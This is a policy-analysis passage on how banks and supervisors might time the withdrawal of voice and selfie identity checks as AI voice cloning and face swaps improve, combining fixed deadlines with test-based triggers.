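- In May 2024 Bank of Ireland announced that it would add voice biometrics to its phone service, according to Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*.
- Between July and November 2025 the British tax authority, HMRC, introduced voice verification on five of its phone services. HMRC's *Voice Biometrics Project* (2025) explains that callers enrol and then say "my voice is my password", and that those who can't enrol answer security questions.
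- In August 2026 Microsoft announced a trial of voice verification for call centres, in Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026).

These organisations may have added other safeguards, such as detectors for synthetic speech. But a longer buffer would probably have made little difference, because they were adopting voice checks more than a year after a free tool had beaten one. A warning gives people useful time only if they have already agreed how to respond.

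Staged release could still help an organisation that has a plan. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that the value of protective measures depends on how much time passes between a company disclosing a capability to governments and that capability reaching malicious users. By that reasoning, a private briefing for ministers is of little use to a bank unless somebody passes the information on. An AI company could instead let banks test a new voice or video model before release. Anthropic took this approach to software flaws with Claude Mythos Preview. Three extra months would be enough for the example bank to replace its voice check, but not its selfie check or passkeys.

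Governments could try to lengthen the buffer by restricting access to AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* objects that such controls are extraordinarily expensive, and that nuclear controls were enforceable partly because weapons need enriched uranium. Voice-cloning programs need no comparable ingredient. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) recommend doing more to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread. A bank may benefit more from holding large payments for a day, so that it can cancel fraudulent ones, than from another month's warning.

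### Deadlines and triggers together

Fixed deadlines are good at getting organisations to fund changes and suppliers to make them. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates told banks to stop using text and email codes by 31 March 2026, and Emirates NBD expected to finish its remaining changes about two weeks early, according to Khaleej Times' *No more OTPs*. A supplier can also force the change. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* reports that Amazon ended its voice verification service on 20 May 2026, a year after it stopped taking new customers. Microsoft is retiring the text and phone-call codes it provides for Entra ID, a login service for organisations, and making passkeys the default (Microsoft, 2026). The cut-off is 1 February 2027, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft is killing off SMS authentication codes* (2026). A bank that buys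 such a service has to budget for the change whether or not its managers are convinced of the threat.

But a deadline can be too early or too late, and it may push organisations towards a poor substitute. Varghese reports in *More UAE banks now tighten security with biometrics logins, AI fraud checks* that the Emirati rules accept biometrics, among other replacements for codes. A fingerprint that unlocks a key on the customer's own phone is a sound replacement, but a face video sent to the bank may itself need replacing within a few years.

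A trigger follows the evidence more closely, but people can miss it or argue about it. Testers may use last year's tools, or criminals may have better ones. The organisation may also prefer not to find out, because withdrawing a check is expensive and annoys customers. Suppliers will dispute results that threaten their products. When OpenAI recommended phasing out voice authentication, ValidSoft, which sells it, called the idea "misguided and incorrect" in *Security Implications of OpenAI's Voice Engine* (2024). Someone outside the team that runs the check should therefore do the testing. The bank should also agree the trigger with its supervisor beforehand and name one manager who can act on it without calling a meeting.

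The two methods work best together if the deadline is the latest possible withdrawal date and the trigger can only bring withdrawal forward. If *D* is the deadline, *T* the date on which the trigger is met and *y* the replacement time, the bank withdraws the check on the earlier of *D* and *T* + *y*. The example bank might set *D* at the end of 2028 for its selfie check. If face swaps reach the 1.2% trigger in March 2027, the bank withdraws the check by September 2027. If face swaps never reach the trigger, or the tests fail to detect that they have, the bank still withdraws the check at the end of 2028 unless the supervisor agrees to an extension based on new tests.

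The bank can also set dates for its preparations, because these depend on the bank rather than on its attackers. It could finish its inventory by March 2027, rehearse every fallback by June and add the right to run tests to its supplier contracts at the next renewal. If a trigger fired in July, the bank would already know how long replacement takes.

Bank supervisors have started to set dates in response to AI capabilities. In May 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) told banks to fix technical weaknesses faster because AI was shortening the time available, while US regulators had set no formal expectations (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*). By July the ECB had given banks until 31 October to close gaps in their defences against AI-assisted attacks (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*). That order covered cybersecurity in general, but a supervisor could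 set a similar deadline for identity checks by requiring every bank to stop accepting a remote check within a fixed number of months after a public laboratory shows that common tools defeat it.

A false alarm would still do harm, because the bank would turn away honest applicants to guard against an attack that few criminals were using. The bank can limit this by acting in two steps. When one fake gets through in a test, it stops relying on the selfie check alone for accounts with high payment limits and repeats the test with several hundred more attempts. If the second test confirms that the rate is above the trigger, the bank withdraws the check for all accounts. The repeat should take days, because any longer delay uses up time that the bank allowed for the replacement when it set the trigger.
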